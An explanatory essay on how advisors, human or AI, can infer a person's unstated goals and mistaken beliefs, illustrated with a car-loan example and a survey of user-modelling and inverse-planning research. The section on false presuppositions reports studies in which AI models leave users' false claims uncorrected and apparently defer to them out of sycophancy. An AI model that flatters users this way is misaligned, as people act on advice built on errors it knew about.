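# Inferring a person's goals and beliefs through dialogue before advising them

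## What an advisor needs to know and a request leaves out

People who ask for advice usually state only part of what they want and know, and say little about what they take for granted. An advisor, whether a bank clerk or an AI assistant, has to infer the rest from what the person says and does, and can check the inference by talking to them. Philosophers and linguists study this kind of inference as part of how conversation works. By the 1980s computer scientists had taken it up as "user modelling", which means giving a program explicit assumptions about the person using it. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, argued that much of the frustration of using computers came from programs that do what people say and not what they mean, and that such programs lacked a good model of their users.

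### One request, three explanations

Take an invented case. A person writes to an advisor: "I have €6,000 in savings. How do I use it to repay part of my car loan early?" They owe €12,000 at 6% a year, with 36 monthly instalments of €365 to go. Under their contract, an early repayment shortens the loan and leaves the instalment as it was. The advisor has the contract to hand but knows nothing else about the person. At least three explanations fit the message:

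- A: The person wants to pay less interest. They understand the loan and have other reserves.
- B: Their income is about to fall and they want a lower monthly payment. They believe that early repayment will lower it, which is false for this loan.
- C: They want a mortgage soon, and believe that clearing the car loan matters more than the size of their deposit.

Person A needs little more than instructions. Paying €6,000 now ends the loan after 18 months instead of 36 and saves about €865 in interest. The lender may charge for this, but the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, in the text from the Council of the EU, normally caps the charge at 1% of the sum repaid when more than a year of the loan remains, or €60 here.

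The same instructions would hurt B, who would have no savings left and would still owe €365 the next month, out of a smaller income. If B kept the €6,000, it would cover sixteen instalments. Experian warns in *Should You Make Extra Principal Payments on a Car Loan?* that extra payments use up cash and make an emergency fund harder to build. B should probably keep the money and ask the lender for a longer term or a deferral. The directive lists both among the concessions lenders can make before they start enforcement proceedings, but B, who has not missed a payment, may have to negotiate for them.

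Paying €6,000 towards the loan would halve the debt but not clear it, so for most of the next 18 months C would approach mortgage lenders with the same €365 instalment and a deposit €6,000 smaller. C may still be right that the debt matters more than the deposit, depending on the lender and on how soon they want to buy. The useful advice is to keep the money until a mortgage lender has given figures with and without the payment.

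### Goals, beliefs and plans

A goal is the state of affairs a person wants, as distinct from what they ask for. A, B and C all ask how to make a repayment, but B's goal is to get through a drop in income. Kass and Finin take a similar distinction from James Allen's work on dialogue. A traveller asks a station attendant when the next train to the airport leaves. The traveller's immediate aim is to learn the time, and their underlying aim is to board the train.

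A belief is whatever a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. Knowledge is the part of those beliefs that is correct and well founded. Kass and Finin use the two words interchangeably, because a program modelling someone has no access to objective truth and so cannot tell knowledge from belief. But an advisor who has the loan contract can tell them apart, and B's case depends on the difference.

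B's mistake is easy to make because lenders differ. The Banco de España (2021), in *Procedures for early repayment of a debt*, tells borrowers that a partial repayment can either shorten the loan or reduce the instalment, and that the contract may specify which. Zopa, in *Can I make extra repayments towards my car finance?*, says that paying extra reduces monthly repayments and leaves the term unchanged. At Revolut, an extra payment shortens the loan or reduces the last instalment, and the next instalment is still due as usual. Someone who once borrowed from Zopa could carry over a belief that was true of the old loan. Kass and Finin describe the same thing among people learning the text editor Emacs, who expect it to work like the editor they used before. An advisor who knows about the old editor can address the misunderstanding directly.

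Early advisory programs often could not represent errors like this. In their review of the field, *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, Zukerman and Litman point out that many systems implicitly treated the user's beliefs as a subset of the system's own. Such a system can represent a person who has never heard of early repayment, but not one who misunderstands it.

An assumption is an unstated belief that a request depends on. B assumes that the instalment will fall. A assumes that paying early saves interest. This is true here because the EU directive entitles borrowers who repay early to a reduction in the total cost of the credit. It is not true everywhere. Experian describes car loans on which the lender fixes the total interest in advance, so paying faster saves none of it.

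A plan is the steps a person intends, together with their beliefs about how those steps lead to the goal. B plans to pay in €6,000, see the instalment drop, and live on the smaller income. The goal is reasonable, but the instalment will not drop. Kass and Finin's traveller can have the same problem. If he says he has a plane to catch at 5:15 and no train will get him there in time, a helpful attendant tells him so and perhaps suggests another way, instead of just reading out the next departure. Zukerman and Litman mention a 1987 program by Peter van Beek that similarly pointed out where a user's plan clashed with their goals or preferences and offered alternatives.

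A hypothesis is a possible combination of goal and beliefs that would explain what the person said or did. A, B and C are hypotheses. There are others (some people hate owing money), and one person can fit more than one.

### Information, advice and delegated tasks

How much a wrong hypothesis costs depends on what the person is asking the advisor to do.

Even when someone requests only a fact, such as the fee for early repayment, their goal affects what counts as a good answer. Kass and Finin imagine a student asking a course advisor, "Is Professor Smith teaching Expert Systems next semester?" The answer is no, but a helpful advisor adds information that suits the student's goal. A student who wants that course with that professor should hear that Smith will teach it the year after. One who only wants the course should hear that Professor Jones is teaching it, and one who mainly wants Smith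 should hear which course Smith is teaching instead. If the advisor guesses the goal wrong, the student still gets a true answer, along with one useless sentence, and can ask again.

Someone who requests advice wants help with a decision. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) identifies such requests in public logs of conversations with AI systems. It counts messages in which people ask for help deciding something about their own situation, and leaves out factual and how-to questions in which the person has no personal stake. The car-loan message is worded as a how-to question, but the savings and the debt are the person's own, and an advisor who only explains the procedure has in effect endorsed the repayment. A wrong guess can cost the person their savings. The person can still reject bad advice before acting on it, but this protects B very little, because B's false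 belief makes the advice look good.

When a person delegates a task, the advisor may act on a guess about what the person wants. An AI assistant with access to the person's accounts might transfer the €6,000 without anyone reviewing the decision first, and the lender may have no duty to return the money.

EU law makes comparable distinctions for people taking out credit, though not for people paying it back. The closer a lender comes to making the decision for the consumer, the less the law lets it assume. A lender must explain a proposed loan well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits them. Before recommending a loan, the lender must also find out about the consumer's finances, preferences and objectives. No lender may infer consent to a loan from a pre-ticked box, because the consumer has to agree by a clear act.

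### Why people leave things out

People often leave things out because conversation normally works without them. In the classic account, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers generally follow a "cooperative principle" of fitting their contributions to the accepted purpose of the exchange. They try to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as that purpose requires, and they expect the same of others. In his example, a man standing by a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver can infer that he thinks so. Similarly, an advisor can infer from the car-loan message that the person regards the €6,000 as free to spend, since they would otherwise have little reason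 to mention it.

However, Grice's account covers only what speakers expect their hearers to work out. B believes that early repayment lowers the instalment but does not expect the advisor to work this out. An advisor could therefore understand everything B meant, miss this belief, and give B bad advice.

In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) defines common ground as everything that the members of a group take themselves to share: what they know, believe, perceive and assume. Some of it comes from experiences they have had together and some from belonging to the same community, such as a profession or a city. People leave out what they think is already shared, and they can misjudge what that includes. A customer who has discussed a new job with a bank clerk may expect the clerk to remember it. The same customer has far less common ground with a chatbot, since chatbots,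 Clark notes, lack the biographies from which people build personal common ground. People repair gaps in common ground as they talk. Clark quotes an exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the phrase ("Have a car?"), he confirms it, and only then does she answer. People aim for understanding that is good enough "for current purposes", not perfect, so an advisor handling the car loan needs to establish less before quoting the fee than before moving the money.

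A person may also not know what is relevant. Grice observed that "information, like money, is often given without the giver's knowing" how the recipient will want to use it. B has no reason to mention the coming pay cut when asking about procedure. B also cannot flag the belief about the instalment as doubtful, because B assumes that is how loans work.

People also tend to ask about the means they have chosen instead of their goal, which programmers call the XY problem. Someone wants X, thinks Y would achieve it, and asks only about Y. In an exchange on xyproblem.info, a user called bob asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper gives him the command, then asks what he really wants, which is the file extension. Extensions are not always three letters long, so the command would fail on some files.

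*How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, Eric Raymond's guide for people seeking technical help, tells them to describe the goal, not the step. Raymond's bad example asks how to get a drawing program's colour picker to accept a certain kind of code. In the good version, the person explains that they want to replace an image's colour table, so a helper can suggest a better tool. The advice is sound, but Raymond observes that the people who most need it often do not realise that their path is wrong. Until they suspect this, they will not think to describe the goal, so it is largely up to the advisor to look past the step. An advisor can also enquire too far. Person A really does want to know how to repay part of a loan, and would find questions about their deeper motives tiresome.

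Some people have not decided what they want. Baek and colleagues contrast a request for a quiet laptop under $1,500 that has 16GB of memory and a 14-inch screen with the message "any laptop you'd suggest? not really sure what I need". The person who wrote the vaguer message may not have a settled goal yet, and the conversation has to help them form one. In the study's data, people who gave more specific requirements tended to have more settled preferences, as far as a language model could judge from the text, though the correlation was modest (about 0.36). Length was a poor guide, since roughly one advice request in six in the largest of the study's three collections was long but contained little usable information. The car-loan message is short and exact, but it is exact only about the means. C could have written it without having decided whether to buy a home next year or in five years.

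Some people hold things back on purpose. Kass and Finin cite Karen Spärck Jones's example of a pensioner who distorts the facts when claiming benefits, either to get more money or out of distrust of the government or computers. B might hold back out of embarrassment about losing a job.

### The order of the work

For the car loan, an advisor's work runs roughly as follows:

1. Work back from the message to the goals and assumptions that could have produced it. This is how an advisor arrives at B and C at all, since neither the pay cut nor the mortgage appears in the wording.
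2. Weigh the explanations against one another, by how common each is among people with car loans and how well each fits what this person wrote.
3. Decide whether to ask, answer or act. A question takes up the person's time, and it earns its place only if the reply could improve the advice.
4. If a question is worthwhile, choose one that could show the favoured guess to be wrong. "What would you like to be different once you've made the repayment?" gives B an opening to mention the monthly payment. "So you want to save on interest?" invites a yes from almost anyone.
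5. Advise or act on what has come out, which for B includes explaining that the instalment will stay at €365.

The person's reply may rule out all three hypotheses, for example if they are getting divorced and want the car out of joint names. The advisor then has to form new ones.

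## Working back from a request to the goal and assumptions behind it

An advisor can treat a request as evidence and reason backwards from it:

1. State what the person asked or did.
2. Ask what they would have to want and believe for it to make sense.
3. Compare those beliefs with your own.
4. Locate the difference.

Person B's request about the car loan makes sense if B wants to lower the monthly payment and believes that early repayment will do so. Under the contract it will not, so the advisor and B agree that B can repay early and disagree only about the effect. Person A understands the loan, so the same procedure reveals no disagreement between A and the advisor.

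### Finding the obstacle

Computer scientists worked out a version of this procedure in the late 1970s. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) discusses an exchange in which one person asks "Where's the nearest service station?" and another replies "It's closed." The reply does not answer the question, but it is more useful than a correct answer would be. "Two blocks east" alone would mislead, and adding it to "It's closed" would be pointless.

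The helper's reasoning is roughly that someone who wants to know where a service station is probably wants to go there, and probably wants to buy petrol. The station must be open for them to do that, but it is closed. The helper has found an obstacle to a plan that the other person never stated. Perrault and colleagues regarded spotting such obstacles, and sometimes helping to overcome them, as part of ordinary cooperation.

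Two years later, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen set out the steps as rules. One rule is that someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects. A shop assistant who hears "Where are the steaks?" can infer that the customer wants steaks, decide to fetch them, and reply "How many do you want?", though the customer may have meant to pick them up without help. A program using these rules acted as an information clerk at a railway station, where passengers wanted little except to board or meet trains.

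None of the rules is certain, so an advisor also needs ways to reject bad chains of reasoning. Perrault and colleagues suggested distrusting a chain that ends in something already true. A diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" knows that the neighbour can, so the diner must want something further. They also suggested distrusting a chain that leads to an action whose requirements are known to be hard to meet. This test works only if it is based on what the person asking knows. If someone asks about a petrol station that the helper knows is closed, a helper who relied on their own knowledge would wrongly reject the explanation that the person wants to buy petrol there.

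### Pollack's account of mistaken plans

In *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986), Pollack argued that earlier programs went wrong by assuming that the person and the advisor share the same beliefs about actions. One of Allen's rules let a program infer that if a person wants some condition to hold, they may want to do an action that requires it. The rule did not specify who believes that the action requires the condition. If the advisor believes this, the person may not be reasoning that way. If the person believes it, the rule does not explain how the advisor found out. In practice, Allen's program attributed one set of beliefs about how actions work to both of them. Such a program could in principle handle someone who has a fact wrong, such as whether a station is open, but it could not represent someone like B, who is wrong about what an action does.

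Pollack's remedy was to treat a plan as a state of mind instead of a recipe. Suppose you believe that your friend Kathy is in hospital, and you plan to find out how she is by phoning her there. If she has already gone home, the call will fail, but you still have a plan. On this account, a person has a plan to reach a goal through certain acts if they:

- believe that they can perform each act;
- believe that performing the acts will achieve the goal;
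- believe that each act plays a part in this;
- intend to perform each act, as a way of reaching the goal and with each playing its part.

A person can have a plan even if some of the beliefs behind it are false, but any false belief makes the plan invalid. To keep the analysis manageable, Pollack considered only plans in which doing one thing amounts to doing the next, as typing a delete command amounts to deleting a message. The model excludes plans with preparatory steps.

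Pollack's main example is a computer user who writes "I want to prevent Tom from reading my mail file" and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The advisor infers a one-step plan to keep Tom out by changing the permissions. The advisor may disagree with the user about whether the user can change the permissions, whether the change would keep Tom out, or whether the user can keep Tom out at all. Pollack gave replies for five of the cases below, and the replies for the other two possible cases follow the same pattern.

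| Can the user set this permission? | Would the setting keep Tom out? | Can the user keep Tom out at all? | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Give the command. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Explain that the setting is unavailable, and suggest a password-protected directory. |
| No | Yes | No | Explain that neither the setting nor the goal is possible. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Give the command, but warn that permissions do not bind the system manager, who is Tom. |
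| No | No | Yes | Explain that the setting is unavailable and would not stop Tom anyway. |
| Yes | No | No | Give the command, but warn that neither it nor anything else will stop Tom. |
| No | No | No | Explain that the setting is unavailable, would not work, and has no substitute. |
| Yes | Yes | No | None, because this case is contradictory. |

The last row is contradictory because if the user can change the setting, and changing it keeps Tom out, then the user can keep Tom out. That leaves seven of the eight combinations.

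B belongs in the fourth row because B can make the payment, but it will not lower the instalment, and B may be able to lower it another way, by negotiating a longer term. Pollack added that the reply depends on what is relevant as well as on the fault; in this case, B hardly needs the payment instructions.

A request that an advisor thinks will not achieve the person's goal still makes sense if the advisor can see why the person thinks it will. Someone who wants to talk to Kathy might ask for the hospital's number, and an advisor who knows that she has left can explain the mistake. If the person instead asks how to stand on their head, the natural reply is "Huh?", because the advisor cannot see why they think that would help.

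So Pollack required the advisor to explain the person's belief in each link, as well as identify it. The explanation takes the form of a general rule, written CGEN(*a*, *g*, *C*), which means that doing *a* achieves *g* provided that the conditions *C* hold. The advisor's own rule is that restricting a file to a group keeps a reader out, provided that the reader is not in the group and is not the system manager. The user could have gone wrong in either of two ways:

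- They know the rule but have a fact wrong, because they do not realise that Tom is the system manager. The advisor should tell them that he is.
- They have the rule without its last condition, because they do not realise that the manager can read everything. The advisor should tell them that permissions do not apply to managers.

If the advisor believes that the user knows Tom is a faculty member, neither explanation works, since a faculty-only setting would obviously let him in. The request then makes no sense to the advisor, even though its wording is the same.

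The distinction is useful for B too. Early repayment lowers the instalment under some loan contracts but not others. If B thinks it does so for every loan, the advisor should explain that loans differ. If B knows this but has misremembered the contract, pointing to the clause is enough.

Pollack implemented the model in a demonstration program called SPIRIT, which answered a few key questions about computer mail. The program showed that a computer could carry out the reasoning, but not how often it would identify real people's mistakes.

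### When the advisor is wrong

In a footnote, Pollack noted that the model assumes the advisor's own beliefs are complete and correct. She thought this reasonable for a program that answers questions, but wrote that more general systems would have to abandon the assumption and sometimes update their own beliefs when they found a disagreement. For example, C wants a mortgage soon, and an advisor who is sure that the deposit matters more than the car loan would judge C's plan to be flawed. But C may be right, since the disagreement alone doesn't show whose belief is false.

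The advisor can also be wrong about what the plan is. Carberry's *Modeling the User's Plans and Goals* described a program that built a model of a student's plan over a whole conversation. A student who asks whether Political Science 210 runs in the spring probably wants to take it, perhaps to meet a breadth requirement or perhaps as part of a degree in the subject. Later questions may show which. Carberry warned that the model could come to differ from the student's real plan, and proposed recording how well supported each part was so that the program could reconsider the least supported parts first.

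An advisor has to guess some of what a person wants, because otherwise it would have to ask about everything. In a 1990 paper, Carberry gave the example of someone who asks how late a supermarket is open. The person might want to cash a cheque, but a sensible helper assumes that they want groceries and revises that assumption if necessary. Carberry's program made such a guess only when it was plausible enough and much more plausible than the alternatives. The thresholds depended on what was at stake. Carberry also preferred guesses that the program could justify in plain terms to guesses that were merely the most probable, because people forgive a mistake more readily when they can see the reason for it.

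### What people reveal about their knowledge

An advisor can learn a good deal about what someone believes from how they ask. Chin (1988), in *Intelligent Agents as a Basis for Natural Language Interfaces*, described KNOME, part of a program that advised people on using UNIX. KNOME sorted users into novices, beginners, intermediates and experts, and sorted facts into simple, mundane, complex and esoteric. It assumed, for example, that an intermediate user knows all the simple facts, most of the mundane ones and a few of the complex ones. About three clues were typically enough to place a user in one of the four groups.

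In one demonstration, one user asks how to delete a file, and another asks how to find a file's "inode", a fairly advanced UNIX concept. Both then ask what the command *ruptime* does. The first user gets a full description. The second gets a shorter answer that would be useless to anyone who doesn't know *uptime*: *ruptime* is like *uptime*, except that it covers every machine on the network.

KNOME accepted what people said about their own knowledge. It assumed that someone who uses a term correctly understands it, and that someone who asks about a thing does not know it. When the clues conflicted, it assumed ignorance, since a person can type a command's name just to ask what it does. A user who reported typing *del*, the delete command in another operating system, revealed that they knew that command and had wrongly carried it over to UNIX. Chin also described inferring that people understand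 a new term if they don't ask what it means, but did not implement this. The levels came from an informal survey of former UNIX consultants, who had also built the program, so they reflect the consultants' impressions of their clients, not measurements.

Kass (1987), in *Implicit Acquisition of User Models in Cooperative Advisory Systems*, looked for rules, applicable to any subject, for inferring what a person knows. He studied transcripts of nearly 100 calls to a Philadelphia radio programme about personal finance, broadcast in February 1982, and drew up 18 rules, several of which concern what callers leave out.

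One caller had $2,250 to invest and asked whether to choose a fixed or a variable rate. He mentioned $5,000 in a money market fund and three stocks only when questioned. Kass's rule is that someone who omits a relevant fact either has not heard of it, does not know its value, or does not realise that it matters. This caller plainly did not realise that his other holdings mattered. Another caller volunteered his age, his recent marriage and both spouses' incomes, which suggests that he knew what an adviser would take into account.

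People leave out steps in their reasoning as well as facts. After the price of GM stock had fallen sharply, one caller asked, "I've got 350 shares of GM stock, need I say more?" Kass inferred that the caller shared the host's conclusion about the stock, but not all the analysis behind it.

These rules only partly help to interpret the car-loan message. The writer knows that partial early repayment exists and doesn't mention income or other savings, which fits both A and B.

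Kass presented the rules as reasonable defaults with many exceptions, and had not yet tested them. Like Pollack, he assumed that the expert is right. One caller kept $10,000 in a savings account, which the host thought was far too much. Kass took this as a sign that she did not know the case against savings accounts. When the host asked why she kept so much there, she said that her health was uncertain and she might need the money. The host could not have inferred this reason from the amount alone. The host still recommended moving most of the money, and may have been right.

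### False assumptions in the question itself

Sometimes the wording of a question shows the person's mistake. A presupposition is something that must be true for a question to make sense. Kass gave the example "Which students received A's in CIS577 last fall?" If nobody taught the course that term, "none" is a true answer, but it leaves the questioner believing that somebody did.

Current AI models can make the same error. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first asked three cancer physicians to rate answers to 25 patient questions. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, against 3.20 for medical social workers. But the physicians noticed that the models often did not correct patients' misconceptions. One person's mother had advanced lymphoma, and the person's companions had said there would be no treatment. The person asked what to expect. The model described palliative care,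 although even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

The researchers then wrote 585 questions containing false presuppositions, and physicians checked them. The best model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, fully corrected 27% of them. GPT-4-Turbo, which had given the best-rated medical answers, corrected 15%, so knowing medicine and checking a patient's assumptions appear to be separate skills. In a later version of *Cancer-Myth*, which added GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, no model exceeded 43%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because nearly all the questions were ones that a model had already got wrong.

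The problem also occurs in real questions, not just invented ones. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collected 1,103 questions from patients in which a physician had challenged a false or harmful assumption. The questions contained 1,875 such assumptions, with up to five in a single question.

How firmly a person states an assumption also affects whether a model challenges it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. They tested models that reason in writing before they answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37–70% when the request was most insistent. The researchers suspect that models treat a stated belief as a wish for agreement,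 a form of sycophancy. If so, the models are inferring the wrong goal from the request. The most insistent requests are a debatable test, though, since someone who orders an article in support of a claim may want a one-sided article.

Ordinary tasks can contain errors too. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) put false claims in routine instructions, such as a request to explain why GPT-4 had reached 10 trillion parameters. Models tended to carry out the task without correcting claims they knew to be false.

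An advisor can also challenge too much. A common way to catch false assumptions is to have a model list a question's presuppositions and check each one. But most real questions contain no false presuppositions, and *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checkers make ordinary answers worse by rejecting whatever they cannot prove. Suppose 5 questions in 100 rest on a false assumption. A checker that catches 4 of them but wrongly objects to one in ten of the rest will make four good corrections and about nine or ten mistaken ones.

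Even a perfect checker would not catch B's mistake, because the message B sent does not contain the false belief and would make equally good sense coming from A. The message would have contained the belief if B had asked, "How much will my instalment fall if I repay €6,000?" As it is, an advisor can find the belief only by asking why someone would want to make the payment.

### Guessing from who the person is

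An adviser may be tempted to infer what people know from the group they belong to. The radio host in Kass's transcripts had rules of thumb about "widows", who he supposed knew little about investments beyond those a bank sells. Kass observed that such stereotypes helped the host work quickly, but that rules based on what callers said could account for most of the information he used about them. Chin's program similarly treated a fourth-year computer science graduate student as a likely UNIX expert, but computer science is at least closely related to UNIX, and the program gave precedence to evidence of what the student actually knew.

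It is a mistake to infer a person's goal from their group without checking whether anything they said supports it. If an advisor learns that the writer of the car-loan message is 68, they might assume the writer's income is shrinking and answer B. If the writer is 30, the advisor might assume they are buying a house and answer C. How common each situation is still matters, and the next section shows how to weigh it. But if the guess is wrong, the person may never find out that their age shaped the advice.

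Researchers test AI models for this by changing only the identity cues in a conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 scenarios, each in matched versions containing hints about the user's race, gender or age, an explicit statement of that identity, or neutral filler.

Experiments with speech models show why the neutral version matters. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), models chose between answers that differed only in gender-specific content. They tended to favour the version for women even when they had no information about the user, and hearing a voice made little difference. A woman could therefore think an answer was tailored to her when it was only the default. When the researchers stated the speaker's gender, the models chose the matching answer far more often.

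*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that explicit statements of identity biased answers more than subtler cues did, such as names and conversation histories. It noted that people seldom state their identity so directly in real use. Tests that rely on explicit statements may therefore overstate the problem, and tests that each rely on a single kind of cue may produce different results. The paper also cites earlier research in which tailoring answers to demographic groups made them more helpful. That may be true on average even if some individuals get advice that doesn't suit them.

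An advisor can run a rough version of the same test by imagining the request without the detail about the person's identity. If the advice would change, the advisor must be using that detail to assume something about the person's circumstances, such as that their income is about to fall. The advisor can then check whether anything the person has said supports the assumption, or ask them.

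## Weighing rival explanations of what someone does

Either person A or person B could have written the message about the €6,000. To choose between them, an advisor can ask how common each kind of person is and how likely each would be to write those words. Researchers call this inverse planning because the advisor works backward from an action to the goals and beliefs that would have led a roughly rational person to plan it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a way to model how people understand each other's actions.

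### Bayes' rule for a goal and a belief

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a goal *g* and a belief *b*:

P(*g*, *b* | action) ∝ P(action | *g*, *b*) × P(*g*, *b*)

The last term is the prior, the probability of that combination of goal and belief before the person acted. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. An action can be anything the person does, including writing a message. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The advisor multiplies prior by likelihood for every hypothesis, then divides each result by the total to get the posteriors, which add up to 1.

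Suppose that after the first message the advisor gives A a probability of 0.6, and B and C 0.2 each. The person then asks, "From which month does the lower payment start?" Under B, the person expects the instalment to fall and could easily ask this, so the advisor gives the question a likelihood of 0.6. Under A, the person knows that the instalment will stay at €365 and would ask only if they meant the smaller final payment. Under C, the person is thinking about a mortgage and has no particular reason to ask. The advisor gives the question a likelihood of 0.1 under both A and C.

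| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the question | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: save interest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| B: lower the instalment | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| C: get a mortgage | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Before the question, A was three times as likely as B. The question is six times as likely under B as under A, so B is now twice as likely as A. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all three would leave the posteriors unchanged.

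The advisor now favours a different hypothesis but is almost as uncertain as before. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is zero when one hypothesis is certain. With three hypotheses, it is highest when all are equally likely, at about 1.58 bits. The person's question reduces it only from 1.37 bits to 1.30.

Facts about a person's group belong in the prior. If the writer is 68 and falling incomes are common at that age, the priors might be 0.55 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.05 for C. A is still the best guess, so an advisor who assumed B because of the writer's age would be wrong more often than right. After the question about the lower payment, the probability of B rises to 0.8, mostly because of what the person wrote.

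The rule treats goal and belief together because neither alone determines what a person does. A person D might want to save interest, like A, but wrongly expect the instalment to fall, like B. If D takes 0.1 of A's prior and would ask the question with probability 0.4, the posteriors become roughly 0.22 for A, 0.52 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.17 for D. The probability that the person wants a lower instalment is then 0.52, but the probability that they expect one is about 0.70, so the advisor can be surer of the mistake than of the goal.

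### The roughly rational actor

The likelihoods above are guesses. A computer program needs a rule for producing them, and the usual one is:

P(action | *g*, *b*) ∝ exp(β × value of the action as the person sees it)

People who follow this rule usually choose the action that looks best to them, and they choose bad options less often than mediocre ones. The number β sets how reliably they choose well. If two options differ in value by one unit, a person with β = 0 picks between them at random, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 2.5 picks it 92% of the time. When β is low, actions reveal little, because a person who often chooses badly could have taken almost any action, whatever their reasons.

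The words "as the person sees it" let the rule handle false beliefs. Suppose that keeping the savings is worth 1 unit to B. Repaying seems to be worth 2, because B expects it to lower the instalment, but is really worth 0. With β = 2, someone with B's goal and false belief chooses to repay 88% of the time, while someone with the same goal who understood the loan would do so only 12% of the time. An advisor who assumed that everyone understands their loan would therefore take the wish to repay as strong evidence that the person is *not* trying to lower the instalment.

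One weakness of the rule is that it treats mistakes as random, when many human mistakes are systematic. If someone pays a bill late every month because they forget, the rule will eventually imply that they prefer paying late.

### How well the model matches people's judgements

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people reason about each other in this way. In one of their animations, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean one. Viewers inferred a goal and a false belief together from his path. They concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, though none appears in the scene.

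Sixteen people watched many such scenes and rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had first believed was parked out of sight. The researchers compared the average ratings with a model that used Bayes' rule and assumed the student acted roughly rationally (β = 2.5, chosen to fit the ratings). Across 73 scenes, the correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

Simpler models show which parts of the theory matter. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are. It predicted the desire ratings moderately well (0.72) but not the belief ratings (−0.02). Another assumed that walking takes the student no effort, and it did almost as badly on beliefs (0.10). A third left out mental states and used only the direction in which the student moved. It did worse on desires (0.62) but matched the full model on beliefs (0.77), so the belief ratings alone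 are weak evidence that people reason as the full model does.

In a second experiment, people saw the path but not the food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for predictions based on the direction of movement. This matters for an advisor because a person may know something the advisor does not. If C seems well informed and still wants to clear the car loan before applying for a mortgage, a mortgage lender may have told them to.

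These figures measure agreement with viewers, not accuracy. The student is a moving triangle with no real desires, so nobody could check whether the viewers were right about him. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenes because the behaviour in them made no sense for a rational actor, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that seems irrational.

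### Inferring a mistaken belief from odd behaviour

Behaviour that looks irrational may be sensible given a person's mistaken beliefs about the world. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a method based on this idea. A person first attempts tasks whose goals the researchers already know. A program then searches for beliefs about how the world works that would make the person's actions close to the best available. It uses those beliefs to infer the person's goal in tasks where the goal is unknown.

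Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play made the most sense for a slower version of the game. To help them, a program worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real one.

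Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, and the order varied between people. With help they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" at 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without, even though the program was overriding the commands they gave.

The study does not prove that the players misunderstood the game's physics. Someone who understood it perfectly but reacted slowly might play in much the same way, and the researchers had no independent record of what the players believed. The help worked whichever explanation was right, but an advisor would need to know which one was, since explaining gravity to a player with slow reactions would achieve nothing.

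The method also depends on knowing the person's goals at the start. In a simulation, a rival method that inferred goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Even when the goals are known, the method needs several tasks with different goals. If a person has only ever tried to reach one place, anything they do could be explained by a belief that every action leads there.

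The Lunar Lander program corrected players' moves but not their beliefs. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents SENSEI, a system meant to correct the beliefs. SENSEI represents an expert's knowledge of a task as separate pieces, such as what each action requires and what it does. It compares the steps a person took with those the expert would take, then identifies which pieces the person seems to lack or have wrong and what they seem to believe instead. The researchers trained it on simulated people with one misconception each, but it could also separate two or three overlapping ones.

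The researchers then tested SENSEI on 20 people playing a cooking game. They planted two gaps in each player's knowledge before the start. For example, some players did not know that a key press opens certain doors, or that tomatoes need careful handling. Everyone played once, read SENSEI's tips and played again.

SENSEI found 89.5% of the planted gaps, but only 55.5% of the gaps it reported were planted. On average, people received 1.9 tips that told them something new and 1.6 that did not. They still rated the tips 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness. The overlap between their steps and the expert's rose from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

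According to the abstract, SENSEI corrected 90% of misconceptions, but this figure counts correct diagnoses, not what people learned. The researchers compared each person's second attempt only with their first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They also wrote a tip in advance for each planted gap, which made the last step easier than it would be for an advisor.

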